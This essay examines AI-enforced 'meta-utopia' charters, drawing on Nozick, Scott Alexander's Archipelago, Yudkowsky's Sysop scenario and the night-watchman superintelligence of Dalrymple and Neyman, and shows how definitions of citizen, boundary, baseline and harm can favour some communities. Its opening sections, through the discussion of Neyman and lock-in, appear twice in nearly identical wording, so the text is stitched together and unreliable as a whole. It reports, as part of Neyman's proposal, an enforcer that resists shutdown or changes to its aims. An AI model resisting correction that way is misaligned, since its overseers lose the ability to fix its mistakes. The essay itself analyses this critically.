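# How the definitions in a charter between communities can favour some of them

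## Separate communities under one rule-enforcer

A meta-utopia is a political order in which many communities live by their own values and share only a short list of rules. One community might hold all property in common while its neighbour runs entirely on markets, and the shared rules would stop either from conquering the other or trapping people who want to leave. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in 1974. Several writers on artificial intelligence have since adapted it so that a superintelligent AI, here called the enforcer, applies the shared rules and no community can resist it. The charter is the text or specification that sets out what the enforcer must forbid, permit and protect, and the builders are the people or powers who write the charter and create the enforcer.

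In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) argues that a system of separate communities under one rule-enforcer is the nearest thing AI alignment researchers and the circles around them now have to a consensus on what a good society would look like after very capable AI arrives. Ramsahoye also finds that hardly anyone has studied how it would work. One neglected part is the vocabulary of the common rules, which includes words such as harm, aggression, membership, consent and exit. Someone has to define these words before an enforcer can apply them, and a definition may suit some communities' ways of life better than others.

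### Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people differ too much for one society to suit them all, and that nobody knows enough to design the right society for each kind of person. So he proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community, recruit willing members and run it by rules as strict as those members will accept. Communities that serve their members badly lose them, and others copy the ones that do well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the framework protects the independence of communities and the freedom of individuals to enter and leave. It presumably also enforces the norms of personal freedom, property and contract that Nozick assigned to a minimal state, except where people give up those rights when they join a community. Nozick expected support from utopians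 who want their way of life to exist somewhere, and from those who hope to persuade everyone else to adopt it. He expected opposition from those who would force it on others, and it remains disputed whether a framework that shuts them out is neutral. He left some questions about the rules open, including what people may take with them when they leave and whether they owe anything for an education that the community paid for.

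In the Slate Star Codex essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) turns a similar scheme into a story. He starts with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Almost nobody accepts a strict reading, in which harm means only violence and theft. But counting indirect harms too, such as the effect of tobacco advertising or hostile speech, revives all the old disputes over who may control whom. To avoid these disputes, Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago, where like-minded groups can each found an island society on their own terms.

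A world government, UniGov, then polices relations between the islands. It bans war, and every community contributes to a military whose only job is to stop invasions. It makes islands stop activities that threaten other islands, such as emitting carbon. It blocks unwanted broadcasts so that each community can decide how much contact it has with outside media. Its most important duty concerns children. It sets strict laws on child-rearing, sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands, and gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out. It also taxes people who use a high-tax island's schools and then move away before paying their share.

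Each of these duties depends on a word that someone must define. Carbon is an easy case because the damage is physical. But Alexander's loose reading also allows one island's customs to count as damage to another, so the duty on spillovers reopens, between communities, the kind of question the islands were supposed to settle. Alexander wants UniGov's teachers to give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and devout parents may not agree with UniGov's staff about which view that is. The duty to children also conflicts with the ban on unwanted broadcasts, since a class about other islands is outside information that some communities would refuse. Ramsahoye treats this as a question of how permeable the boundaries between communities should be. Closed boundaries protect a culture but can trap its members. Open ones let people leave, but where communities are weak at passing on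 their values, a single culture may absorb the rest.

### Putting an AI in charge of the rules

UniGov relies on the communities for soldiers, so a large enough group of islands could presumably refuse to go along with it, a check that the AI versions remove.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "Sysop Scenario" in which one AI acts as the operating system of the whole Solar System. He expected a benevolent AI to choose this role for two reasons. If every community had its own superintelligence, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor and consume everyone without equally strong defences. And if defences were perfect, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a "hell polis", his term for a sealed community whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds. Under a Sysop,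 communities might still run their own systems on top of the underlying one, but an attempt to create and abuse a sentient being would fail. In his illustration, a person can do anything with the matter he controls, but gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to make it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Yudkowsky considered this picture too human to be realistic. He also argued that programmers should not choose the scenario, because its merits depend on consequences they may not know.

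David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a narrower enforcer in 2022. His "night-watchman singleton" would guarantee its citizens a basic level of security and do nothing else. People could then have AIs of their own, because the night watchman would stop them from going to war. Dalrymple acknowledged that everything depends on the night watchman never failing.

The alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, reached nearly the same idea independently (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He had a nearer problem in mind, a race between the United States and China to build such a system, and he suggested that a shared night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race. Its duties make a longer list than the name suggests:

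- It keeps the peace, which means preventing invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. Ordinary murders stay with national governments.
- It watches the world closely enough to do this, with as little intrusion as possible.
- It prevents or audits the training of rival superintelligences, and improves itself so that other AIs can safely become more capable too.
- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the founders agreed on in advance.
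- It blocks premature claims to large parts of space.
- It prevents other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI enforces.
- It stops underhanded negotiating tactics, extortion among them.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia that the attempt could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman regards the arrangement as a transition during which humanity, with better advice than it has now, can work out what should come next.

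### A charter one sentence long

Perhaps a shorter charter would leave less to define. Dalrymple wrote one that fits in a sentence, and it makes a good test. His night watchman tries to make a single score as high as possible. On the simplest reading of his sentence, the score is

U = the minimum, over all citizens *i*, of *b*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen *i*'s boundaries and negative if somebody does, and *r*ᵢ is zero if the citizen has at least a baseline level of access to natural resources and negative if the citizen has less. The score can never rise above zero. It depends entirely on the worst-off citizen, so the enforcer cannot make up for an assault on one person by making a million others comfortable.

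Suppose three communities have one million members each. The growers expand by copying minds. The commune owns everything in common. The objectors regard certain practices as wrong wherever they occur, even in places they will never visit. Each community holds 100 units of resources, and the baseline is 60 units per million citizens, so all three are above it.

Then the growers copy themselves until there are four million of them. If every copy is a citizen, the six million citizens need 360 units, but only 300 exist. The enforcer gets its best score by making the worst shortfall as small as possible, so it spreads the resources evenly, at 50 units per million. The growers go from 100 units to 200, while the commune and the objectors drop from 100 to 50 each. If copies are not citizens, nobody loses anything to the growers, but the score doesn't count anything done to the copies, and Yudkowsky's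 hell polis becomes possible again. The outcome therefore depends on the definition of "citizen", even though the sentence that defines the score is the same in both cases.

That calculation assumed that taking resources from the commune violates nobody's boundaries. Whether it does depends on the second word, "boundary". If a citizen's boundary includes their private holdings, the growers' individual property is safe, but the commune's common store belongs to no single citizen and may lie outside every boundary. The objectors may be unprotected for a different reason. Dalrymple, who hopes that researchers can define boundaries mathematically, has remarked that a rule of this kind would probably cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. By the same reasoning, an objector's distress at what the growers do far away would probably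 not count as a violation either. Many readers will think this is right, but it still disadvantages the objectors and not the growers.

The third word, "baseline", means a level of resources in Dalrymple's sentence, and somebody has to set that level and decide whether it applies per person or per community. Yudkowsky worried that people might clone themselves into poverty within seconds, so he sketched an alternative in a footnote. He suggested dividing the matter of the Solar System among the six billion people then alive and tracking property from then on. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give that citizen a minimum share, enough to live on. With the numbers above and a minimum share equal to the 60-unit baseline, the growers would have to stop at about 1.67 million members, and the other two communities would keep their 100 units each. But each community's starting share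 would depend on the record date, the moment at which members are counted. If that is one day after the growers have quadrupled, the growers begin with 200 of the 300 units.

"Baseline" can also mean, more broadly, the situation with which one compares an outcome to decide whether someone was harmed, threatened or coerced. Every charter needs a baseline in this sense, even if it never uses the word. For example, whether the growers harmed the commune by using up a resource may depend on whether one compares the result with last year, with a world without the growers, or with what the commune had a right to expect.

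### Why the first definitions matter more than in ordinary law

Under ordinary law, people have many ways to correct or avoid the effects of a bad definition. Courts can reinterpret a statute and legislatures can amend it. Juries sometimes refuse to convict, officials sometimes choose not to enforce the law, and as a last resort people emigrate or rebel. Several of the duties on Neyman's list are meant to remove the last of these options. An enforcer that protects its own aims and prevents the rise of any rival will apply a mistaken definition as reliably as a good one.

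Neyman does provide for correction. He suggests that a body like a court could settle ambiguities, or that the enforcer could be instructed to simulate the agreement that some panel of people would reach. Another of his options is for the enforcer to work out a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to their power, which would resolve every unclear word partly in favour of the strong. He thinks that changing the duties themselves, or retiring the night watchman, should require a consensus of the major powers. This would make it harder for the strongest party of the day to rewrite the charter, but it would also let any major power that gains from a definition keep it by withholding consent.

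Neyman thinks little will be locked in, because the night watchman mostly keeps the peace and does not decide who gets the universe. He grants that under some specifications it could decide this. That concession seems to me larger than he makes it sound.

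## Separate communities under one rule-enforcer

A meta-utopia is a political order in which many communities live by their own values and share only a short list of common rules. One community might hold all property in common while its neighbour runs entirely on markets, and the common rules would stop either from conquering the other or trapping people who want to leave. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in 1974. Several writers on artificial intelligence have since adapted it so that a superintelligent AI, the enforcer, applies the common rules and no community can resist it. The charter is the text or specification that sets out what the enforcer should forbid, permit and protect, and the builders are the people or powers who write the charter and create the enforcer.

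*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) argues that a society of separate communities under one rule-enforcer is now the nearest thing to a consensus, among AI alignment researchers and the communities around them, on what a good society would look like after very capable AI arrives. It also finds that hardly anyone has studied how this would work. One neglected part is the vocabulary of the shared rules, which includes words such as harm, aggression, membership, consent and exit. Someone has to define these words before an enforcer can apply them, and a definition may suit some communities better than others if they live very differently.

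### Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people differ too much for one society to suit them all, and that nobody knows enough to design the right society for each kind of person. So he proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community, recruit willing members and run it by rules as strict as those members will accept. Communities that serve their members badly lose them, and others copy the ones that do well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the framework protects the independence of communities and the freedom of individuals to enter and leave. It presumably also enforces the norms of personal freedom, property and contract that Nozick assigned to a minimal state, except where people give up those rights on joining a community. Nozick expected support from utopians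 who want their way of life to exist somewhere, and from those who hope to persuade everyone else to adopt it. He expected opposition from those who would force it on others, and people still dispute whether a framework that shuts them out is neutral. He left open questions such as what people may take with them when they leave, and whether they owe anything for an education that the community paid for.

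In his Slate Star Codex essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) turned a similar scheme into a story. He started with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Almost nobody accepts a strict reading of harm that covers only violence and theft. But including indirect harms, such as the effects of tobacco advertising or hate speech, brings back the old fights over who may control whom. To solve this, he imagined a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago, where like-minded groups can each found a society on their own terms.

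A world government, UniGov, then polices relations between the islands. It bans war, and every community contributes to a military whose only job is to stop invasions. If one island threatens another through a spillover such as carbon emissions, UniGov makes it stop. It blocks unwanted broadcasts, so that each community decides how much outside media it receives. Its most important duty concerns children. UniGov sets strict laws on child-rearing, sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands, and gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out. It also taxes people who use a high-tax island's schools and then move away before paying their share.

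Each of these duties depends on a word that someone must define. Carbon is an easy case because the damage is physical. Alexander meant the islands to end disputes such as whether one group's customs indirectly harm another, but the duty on spillovers raises them again between communities. He wants UniGov's teachers to give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", but devout parents and UniGov's staff may disagree on what that view is. The duty to children also conflicts with the ban on unwanted broadcasts, since a class about other islands is outside information that some communities would refuse. Ramsahoye treats this as a problem of how permeable the boundaries between communities should be. Closed boundaries protect a culture but can trap its members. Open ones let people leave, but a single culture may absorb the others where communities are weak at passing on their values.

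### Putting an AI in charge of the rules

UniGov relies on soldiers whom the communities supply, so a large enough group of islands could presumably refuse to cooperate, but the AI versions remove that check.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "Sysop Scenario" in which one AI acts as the operating system of the whole Solar System. He expected a benevolent AI to choose this role for two reasons. If every community had its own superintelligence, sooner or later one would attack and consume everyone without equally strong defences. And if defences were perfect, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of what he called a "hell polis", a sealed community whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds. Under a Sysop, communities might still run their own systems on top of it, but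 an attempt to create and abuse a sentient being would fail. He pictured a person who can do anything with the matter he controls, but gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. He considered this picture too human to be realistic. He also did not think programmers should choose the scenario, since its merits depend on facts about its consequences that they may not know.

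David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a narrower enforcer in 2022. His "night-watchman singleton" would guarantee its citizens a basic level of security and do nothing else. People could then have AIs of their own, because the night watchman would stop them from going to war. Dalrymple acknowledged that the whole arrangement depends on the night watchman never failing.

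The alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, reached a very similar idea independently (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He had a nearer problem in mind, a race between powers such as the United States and China to build such a system, and he suggested that a shared night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty that averts it. Its duties make a longer list than the name suggests:

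- It keeps the peace, which means preventing invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. Ordinary murders stay with national governments.
- It watches the world closely enough to do this, with as little intrusion as possible.
- It prevents or audits the training of rival superintelligences, and improves itself so that other AIs can safely become more capable too.
- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the founders agreed on in advance.
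- It blocks premature claims to large parts of space.
- It prevents other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI enforces.
- It stops underhanded negotiating tactics, extortion among them.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia that the attempt could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman regards this arrangement as a transition during which humanity can use better advice than it has now to work out what should come next.

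### A charter one sentence long

Perhaps a shorter charter would leave less to define. Dalrymple wrote one that fits in a sentence, and it makes a good test. His night watchman tries to make a single score as high as possible. On the simplest reading, the score is

U = the minimum, over all citizens *i*, of *b*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen *i*'s boundaries and negative if somebody does, and *r*ᵢ is zero if the citizen has at least a baseline level of access to natural resources and negative if the citizen has less. The score can never rise above zero. It depends entirely on the worst-off citizen, so the enforcer cannot make up for an assault on one person by making a million others comfortable.

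Suppose there are three communities with one million members each. The growers expand by copying minds. The commune owns everything in common. The objectors regard certain practices as wrong wherever they occur. Each community holds 100 units of resources, and the baseline is 60 units per million citizens, so all three are above it.

Then the growers copy themselves until there are four million of them. If every copy is a citizen, the six million citizens need 360 units, which is more than exist. The enforcer scores best by making the worst shortfall as small as possible, so it spreads the resources evenly, at 50 units per million. The growers go from 100 units to 200, while the commune and the objectors drop from 100 to 50 each. If copies are not citizens, the growers gain nothing by copying, but the score also doesn't count anything done to the copies, so Yudkowsky's hell polis becomes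 possible again. The outcome depends on the definition of "citizen", which the sentence leaves out.

That calculation assumed that taking resources from the commune violates nobody's boundaries. Whether it does depends on the second word, "boundary". If a citizen's boundary includes their private holdings, the growers' individual property is safe, but the commune's common store belongs to no single citizen and may lie outside every boundary. Dalrymple, who hopes that researchers can define boundaries mathematically, has remarked that a rule of this kind would probably cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not deaths from cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. By the same reasoning, the objectors' distress at what the growers do far away would probably not count as a violation either. Many readers will think this is the right answer, but the objectors still lose something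 by it while the growers do not.

The third word is "baseline", which in Dalrymple's sentence means a level of resources. Somebody has to set that level and decide whether it stays fixed as the population grows. In a footnote answering the worry that people might clone themselves into poverty within seconds, Yudkowsky suggested an alternative: divide the available matter among the six billion people alive at the time and track property from then on. Anyone creating a new citizen would have to provide a minimum share, enough for that citizen to live on. With the numbers above and a minimum share equal to the 60-unit baseline, the growers would have to stop at about 1.67 million members, and the other two communities would keep their 100 units each. But the division would depend heavily on the record date, the moment whose headcount the charter uses as its starting point. If members are counted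 one day after the growers have quadrupled, the growers begin with 200 units out of 300.

In a wider sense, a "baseline" is also the state of affairs against which one judges whether an outcome involves harm, a threat or coercion. Every charter needs a baseline in this sense, even if it doesn't use the word. For example, whether the growers harmed the commune by using up a resource may depend on which baseline one chooses: last year, a world without the growers, or what the commune had a right to expect.

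### Why the first definitions matter more than in ordinary law

Ordinary law copes with bad definitions because people get many later chances to deal with them. Courts reinterpret a statute and legislatures amend it. Juries sometimes refuse to convict, officials sometimes choose not to enforce it, and in the last resort people rebel. Two of the duties on Neyman's list, protecting the enforcer's own aims and preventing the rise of any rival, remove that last resort. An enforcer with these duties will apply a mistaken definition as reliably as a good one.

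Neyman suggests several ways to settle ambiguities. A body like a court could rule on them, or the enforcer could be instructed to simulate the agreement that some panel of people would reach. The enforcer could also work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power, which would resolve unclear words partly in favour of the strong. He would require a consensus of the major powers to change the duties themselves or retire the night watchman. This would make it harder for the strongest party of the day to rewrite the charter, but it would also let any major power that gains from a definition keep it by withholding consent.

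Neyman expects the night watchman to lock in very little, because it mostly keeps the peace and does not decide who gets the universe. He grants that certain specifications could lock things in, and this concession may be larger than he suggests. As a reader who replied to him pointed out, war is the last resort behind today's geopolitics, and once an enforcer bans it, each party needs a new fallback, meaning what it gets if the parties make no deal. Present property rights might serve on Earth, but unclaimed resources in space have no obvious equivalent, and a power that disliked the proposed fallback could refuse the whole scheme. So the builders may have to settle some questions at the outset that Neyman hopes to postpone.

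Neyman himself also gives a reason to distrust early settlements. He imagines a treaty of 1700 in which the other major powers give England the entire Milky Way outside the Earth in exchange for Canada. He argues that nobody should honour it today, because those powers did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving up. Both objections apply to the founding definitions of a charter. The first also applies to the compromises behind the United States Constitution, which he cites as a hopeful precedent. One of those compromises concerned the slave trade, and enslaved people had no part in making it.

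### Explicit privilege and hidden bias

One way a charter can favour a party is through an explicit privilege, a clause that gives a named party a right the others lack. Neyman's example, which he dislikes, is that the founders might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from the general ban to get China to join. He also warns against naming the United States and China in the rules for amendment, because either might matter very little in a hundred years. He compares the result to a treaty, still in force today, that gave great power to the Vatican.

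Hidden bias is a lasting advantage that a charter gives some parties through its definitions of general words, without naming them, so deleting names from the charter does not remove it. Suppose the charter for the three communities can be amended only by a consensus of "major powers", and defines a major power as any community with at least a third of all members. On the founding day each community has exactly a third, so each can block an amendment. Once the growers number four million out of six, they are the only major power and can amend the charter alone. The commune would never have signed a clause that gave the growers this right by name, but it might well have signed the definition, which looks even-handed because it treats all three communities alike on the day they sign.

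A reader can find an explicit privilege just by reading the charter. To find this hidden bias, they would also have to know that copies count as members and forecast that one community would multiply. The builders may not have intended the bias. They might have chosen one third because there were three communities. Not every later inequality counts as bias, though. If the growers become rich because they invent something useful, the definitions have not favoured them.

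Changing the definition gives the advantage to other communities. If the charter gives a veto to every community that existed on the founding day, whatever its later size, the growers can no longer take over by multiplying. But this brings back the Vatican problem, even though the charter names no community. A commune that has shrunk to a hundred people can block a change that millions want, and communities founded later have no veto.

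## How the definition of harm decides whose complaints count

A charter that forbids communities to harm each other needs a test to decide which complaints the enforcer should act on. Philosophers have argued about such tests for decades. More recently, computer scientists have written some of them as formulas, partly because driverless cars and medical software may need a test of this kind. The formulas make it fairly easy to see where someone has to make a choice.

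### A formula with an open value

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a situation as a set of variables connected by equations. They give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and they add one further number, the default utility. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up with a utility below the default.
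- The event, as opposed to some alternative to it, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The event does strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off. Suppose a driverless car swerves into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more badly. The swerve harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. Bob may reply that his car should have alerted him, since he could have steered around both the fence and the other car. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve does strict harm. So the verdict depends on which alternatives the model contains.

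The definition allows some surrounding facts to be held fixed when deciding what caused an outcome. This deals with an old puzzle in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. On a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened, the heart attack did him no harm. If one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. A charter needs a similar rule. Otherwise, if two expanding communities both planned to build in front of the commune's collectors, the one that built first could argue that the commune would have lost its light anyway.

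Whether someone has been harmed or merely not helped depends on the default. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default is that he has none and Batman has not harmed him. A diner who leaves no tip also withholds something that would have made the waiter better off. It is plausible to say that the diner harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is to leave one, but not in much of Europe, where the default is no tip.

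Beckers and colleagues see disagreement about the default as an advantage of their definition, because it shows people what they disagree about. For example, two people who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may have different defaults in mind. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. That seems reasonable for a court, which can hear arguments about the default in each case. An enforcer could also hear such arguments, but then its way of choosing defaults would be part of the charter too.

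### The commune's starlight

Suppose 360 units of starlight reach the three communities' region each year. Each community collects 100 and the remaining 60 go to waste. The growers have multiplied to four million, while the commune and the objectors still have one million members each. The commune is building collectors that would raise its supply to 120. Then the growers put up structures that raise their own supply from 100 to 140 and cut the commune's to 80.

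Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the size of a harm as

harm = the lower of *d* and *u*′, minus *u*

where *d* is the default, *u*′ is the utility of the better alternative outcome and *u* is the actual utility. If the result is negative, the harm is zero. Counting each unit of light as one unit of utility, the commune has *u* = 80 and *u*′ = 120. There are at least three plausible defaults:

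- **An equal share.** With six million people and 360 units, each million would get 60. The commune still has more than that, so there is no harm.
- **Holdings at the record date.** The commune had 100, so the harm is 20.
- **What the commune would have reached.** This is 120, so the harm is 40.

The last figure is right only if the commune would have reached 120. If its new collectors would have failed and left it at 100, the formula gives a harm of 20 even with a default of 120. This kind of default requires the enforcer to judge what a community would have achieved, and gives every community a reason to draw up ambitious plans. The equal share has a different weakness, which is that the growers can lower it by copying themselves. Before they multiplied, it was 120 units per million, which would have given the commune its largest complaint. Under the current equal share, the commune has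 no complaint.

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman tests several candidates for a principled baseline. One is how people were before the agent acted. But a patient whose treatment slows a worsening disease ends up worse off than before and has still benefited, so a good baseline should hold outside factors constant. Another is what the agent would otherwise have done. In Immerman's counterexample, an angry man chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him without training in anger management. The choking is plainly a harm, even though the alternative was worse, so the comparison should be with something neutral. Immerman prefers to ask whether people are worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

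For the starlight, this points towards 120, since the commune would have reached that level if the growers had left it alone. But the growers may answer that they did nothing to the commune, because they built on their own territory and caught light that had not yet reached anyone. Immerman also discusses baselines on which neutral conduct means meeting one's obligations and doing no more. An equal share could be such a baseline, but only for someone who already knows what the growers owe the commune. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* describes a more general form of this difficulty, raised by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about rights. If so, a clause against harm cannot settle who is entitled to the light. The builders would have to settle that first, perhaps without noticing.

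Defaults can also change over time. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a drug keeps a patient stable at half of full utility, while surgery would cure the patient completely but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, prescribing the drug does a harm of 0.5. Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default if the patient has taken the drug for years and become used to it, and by that default the drug does no harm. This seems sensible in medicine. But if a charter's default followed what people were used to, the growers could wait out the commune's complaint, because after a generation at 80 units the default would be 80.

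### Default actions, and doing without harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility, asking how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken that action. In their main example, half of all patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered on their own. This fits doctors' preference for treatment 1.

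Richens and colleagues also let the user choose the comparison, and call this "a feature rather than a fault". They would compare a negligent doctor's conduct with standard clinical practice, but would compare the conduct of a passer-by, who has no duty to the patient, with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They compare each treatment with every available alternative and conclude that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, because some patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2.

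*A Causal Analysis of Harm* also objects that the formula of Richens and colleagues always gives a harm of zero if an agent takes the default action, however badly things turn out. This objection matters more for charters. Suppose a charter defined each community's default action as carrying on as it did on the founding day. The growers were already expanding that day, so their further expansion could never count as harm, but the commune's new collectors could, because it had not yet started building them.

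In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace the concept with better-behaved ones. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* presents seemingly lethal counterexamples to both main families of definition, though it then offers its own definition. A charter could follow Bradley's advice by listing specific protections, such as a minimum supply of light for each community. Communities could then see before signing what they would get. But someone would still have to choose the minimum, and people would disagree over whether it should be 60, 100 or 120.

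Newer formal work keeps the comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on AI systems that learn from rewards, defines harm between pairs of actions: an action that does better on average still harms the individuals who would have done better under the other one. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing options in pairs can lead in a circle. They invent three ways of handling tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

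| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One patient in six dies (1); the rest keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get a highly drug-resistant infection (2); half recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five in six get a less resistant infection (3); one in six recovers fully (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. An enforcer that changed policy whenever the change helped at least as many people as it harmed could cycle through policies in the same way, and whoever chose which policies it compared first might decide where it stopped. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility, which is 3.5 for all three options and cannot produce a cycle. But by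 that measure, a policy that ruins half the population does no harm if it enriches the other half by the same amount.

Adding up harms raises another problem, because a community that can copy its members can also copy its complainants. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* partly guards against this by adding a penalty when a policy hits one group much harder than the average person, but the designer has to list the protected groups in advance. A minority that forms after the founding, for instance among the growers' copies, would not be covered unless the list used general terms.

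The communities also could not fully check the enforcer's estimates by watching its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an AI's behaviour reveals only a range for its estimate of the harm it causes. The medical example shows why. If 80 per cent of patients survive with a treatment and 50 per cent without it, the treatment may have harmed anywhere from none to 20 per cent of patients.

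### Stopping the growers harms the growers

Only the commune has complained so far, but the growers also lose something if the enforcer makes them take the structures down. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that economists had misdescribed such cases by asking how to stop A from harming B. Protecting B harms A, he argued, so the choice is which of them may harm the other. For instance, if a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, silencing it harms the confectioner.

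The formula from *Quantifying Harm* also works for the growers. They have 140 units with the structures and 100 without them, and an equal share for four million people is 240 units.

| Baseline | Harm to the commune if the growers build | Harm to the growers if the enforcer stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0 | 40 |
| Holdings at the record date | 20 | 0 |
| What each would otherwise have reached | 40 | 40 |

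The bottom row illustrates Coase's point in numbers. In each of the other two rows, only one side has a complaint, because the baseline already assigns the disputed light to the growers in the first row and to the commune in the second.

Coase then argued that the award may matter less than it seems. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third steer costs $3 in damages. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3. The rule affects who pays but not the size of the herd. This holds only if bargaining costs nothing and there are no wealth effects, meaning that becoming richer or poorer doesn't change what either side will pay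 or accept.

Suppose the structures are worth 70 to the growers, in some shared currency, and the loss of light costs the commune 50. If the commune has the right to its light, the growers buy permission for between 50 and 70. If the growers have the right to build, the commune cannot offer enough to stop them. The structures go up in both cases, but the commune is fully compensated in the first and 50 worse off in the second. Communities with very capable AI advisers might bargain easily, so they could come closer to meeting Coase's conditions than ranchers and farmers do. Even then, the definition of harm would be worth a lot of money to one side.

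The result can fail in several ways:

- **Wealth effects.** Light may be most of what the commune has. Perhaps it can pay no more than 30 to keep the light, but would not sell it for less than 90. Then the growers build if they have the right to, and otherwise cannot afford permission.
- **Costly bargaining.** A commune that owns everything jointly may need the agreement of a million people for each deal.
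- **Refusal to sell.** The objectors may think that taking money to tolerate a wrong would make them part of it.
- **Manoeuvring.** Coase accepted that a rancher might enlarge the herd just to extract a bigger payment, but thought that this would not affect the final herd. The growers could likewise plan structures they have no use for, which comes close to making a threat. And if they multiply to strengthen their position, they cannot undo it afterwards as a rancher can sell off cattle.

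Coase also noted that the parties have to know who is liable before they can bargain. So a charter cannot leave harm undefined and rely on the communities to negotiate.

### Strict harm, loose harm and offence

Starlight can be measured, but many complaints between communities would be about customs and ideas, which are harder to measure. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander describes a Strict Principle of Harm, which covers only violence and theft, and a Loose Principle, which also covers indirect harms. The two principles lead to very different results for complaints about customs and ideas.

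He rejects the Strict Principle because it ignores real damage, such as the extra cancers that cigarette billboards cause. He objects to the Loose Principle because anyone can use it against anyone. One person argues that gay marriage will spread disease, and another that religious schools will produce hate crimes. Such arguments never end, and the stronger group will probably get its way. He thinks liberalism keeps the peace only while everyone accepts its principle as neutral.

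A superintelligent enforcer might weaken part of this objection, because it could perhaps find out whether a custom spreads disease. But it would also find more indirect effects. The commune could show that the growers' wealth draws its young people away, and the growers could show that the objectors' campaigns reduce their recruitment. The enforcer would still need a rule for which of these effects count as harm. By contrast, the Strict Principle favours the growers, because shading a neighbour is not violence, and it is theft only if the light already belonged to the commune.

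The English philosopher John Stuart Mill is the usual source for the idea that power over people is justified only to prevent harm to others. According to the Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* (2016), Mill did not think dislike or "mere offence" was enough to justify it. That still leaves a lot open, and Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, finds many different principles in the literature under that name.

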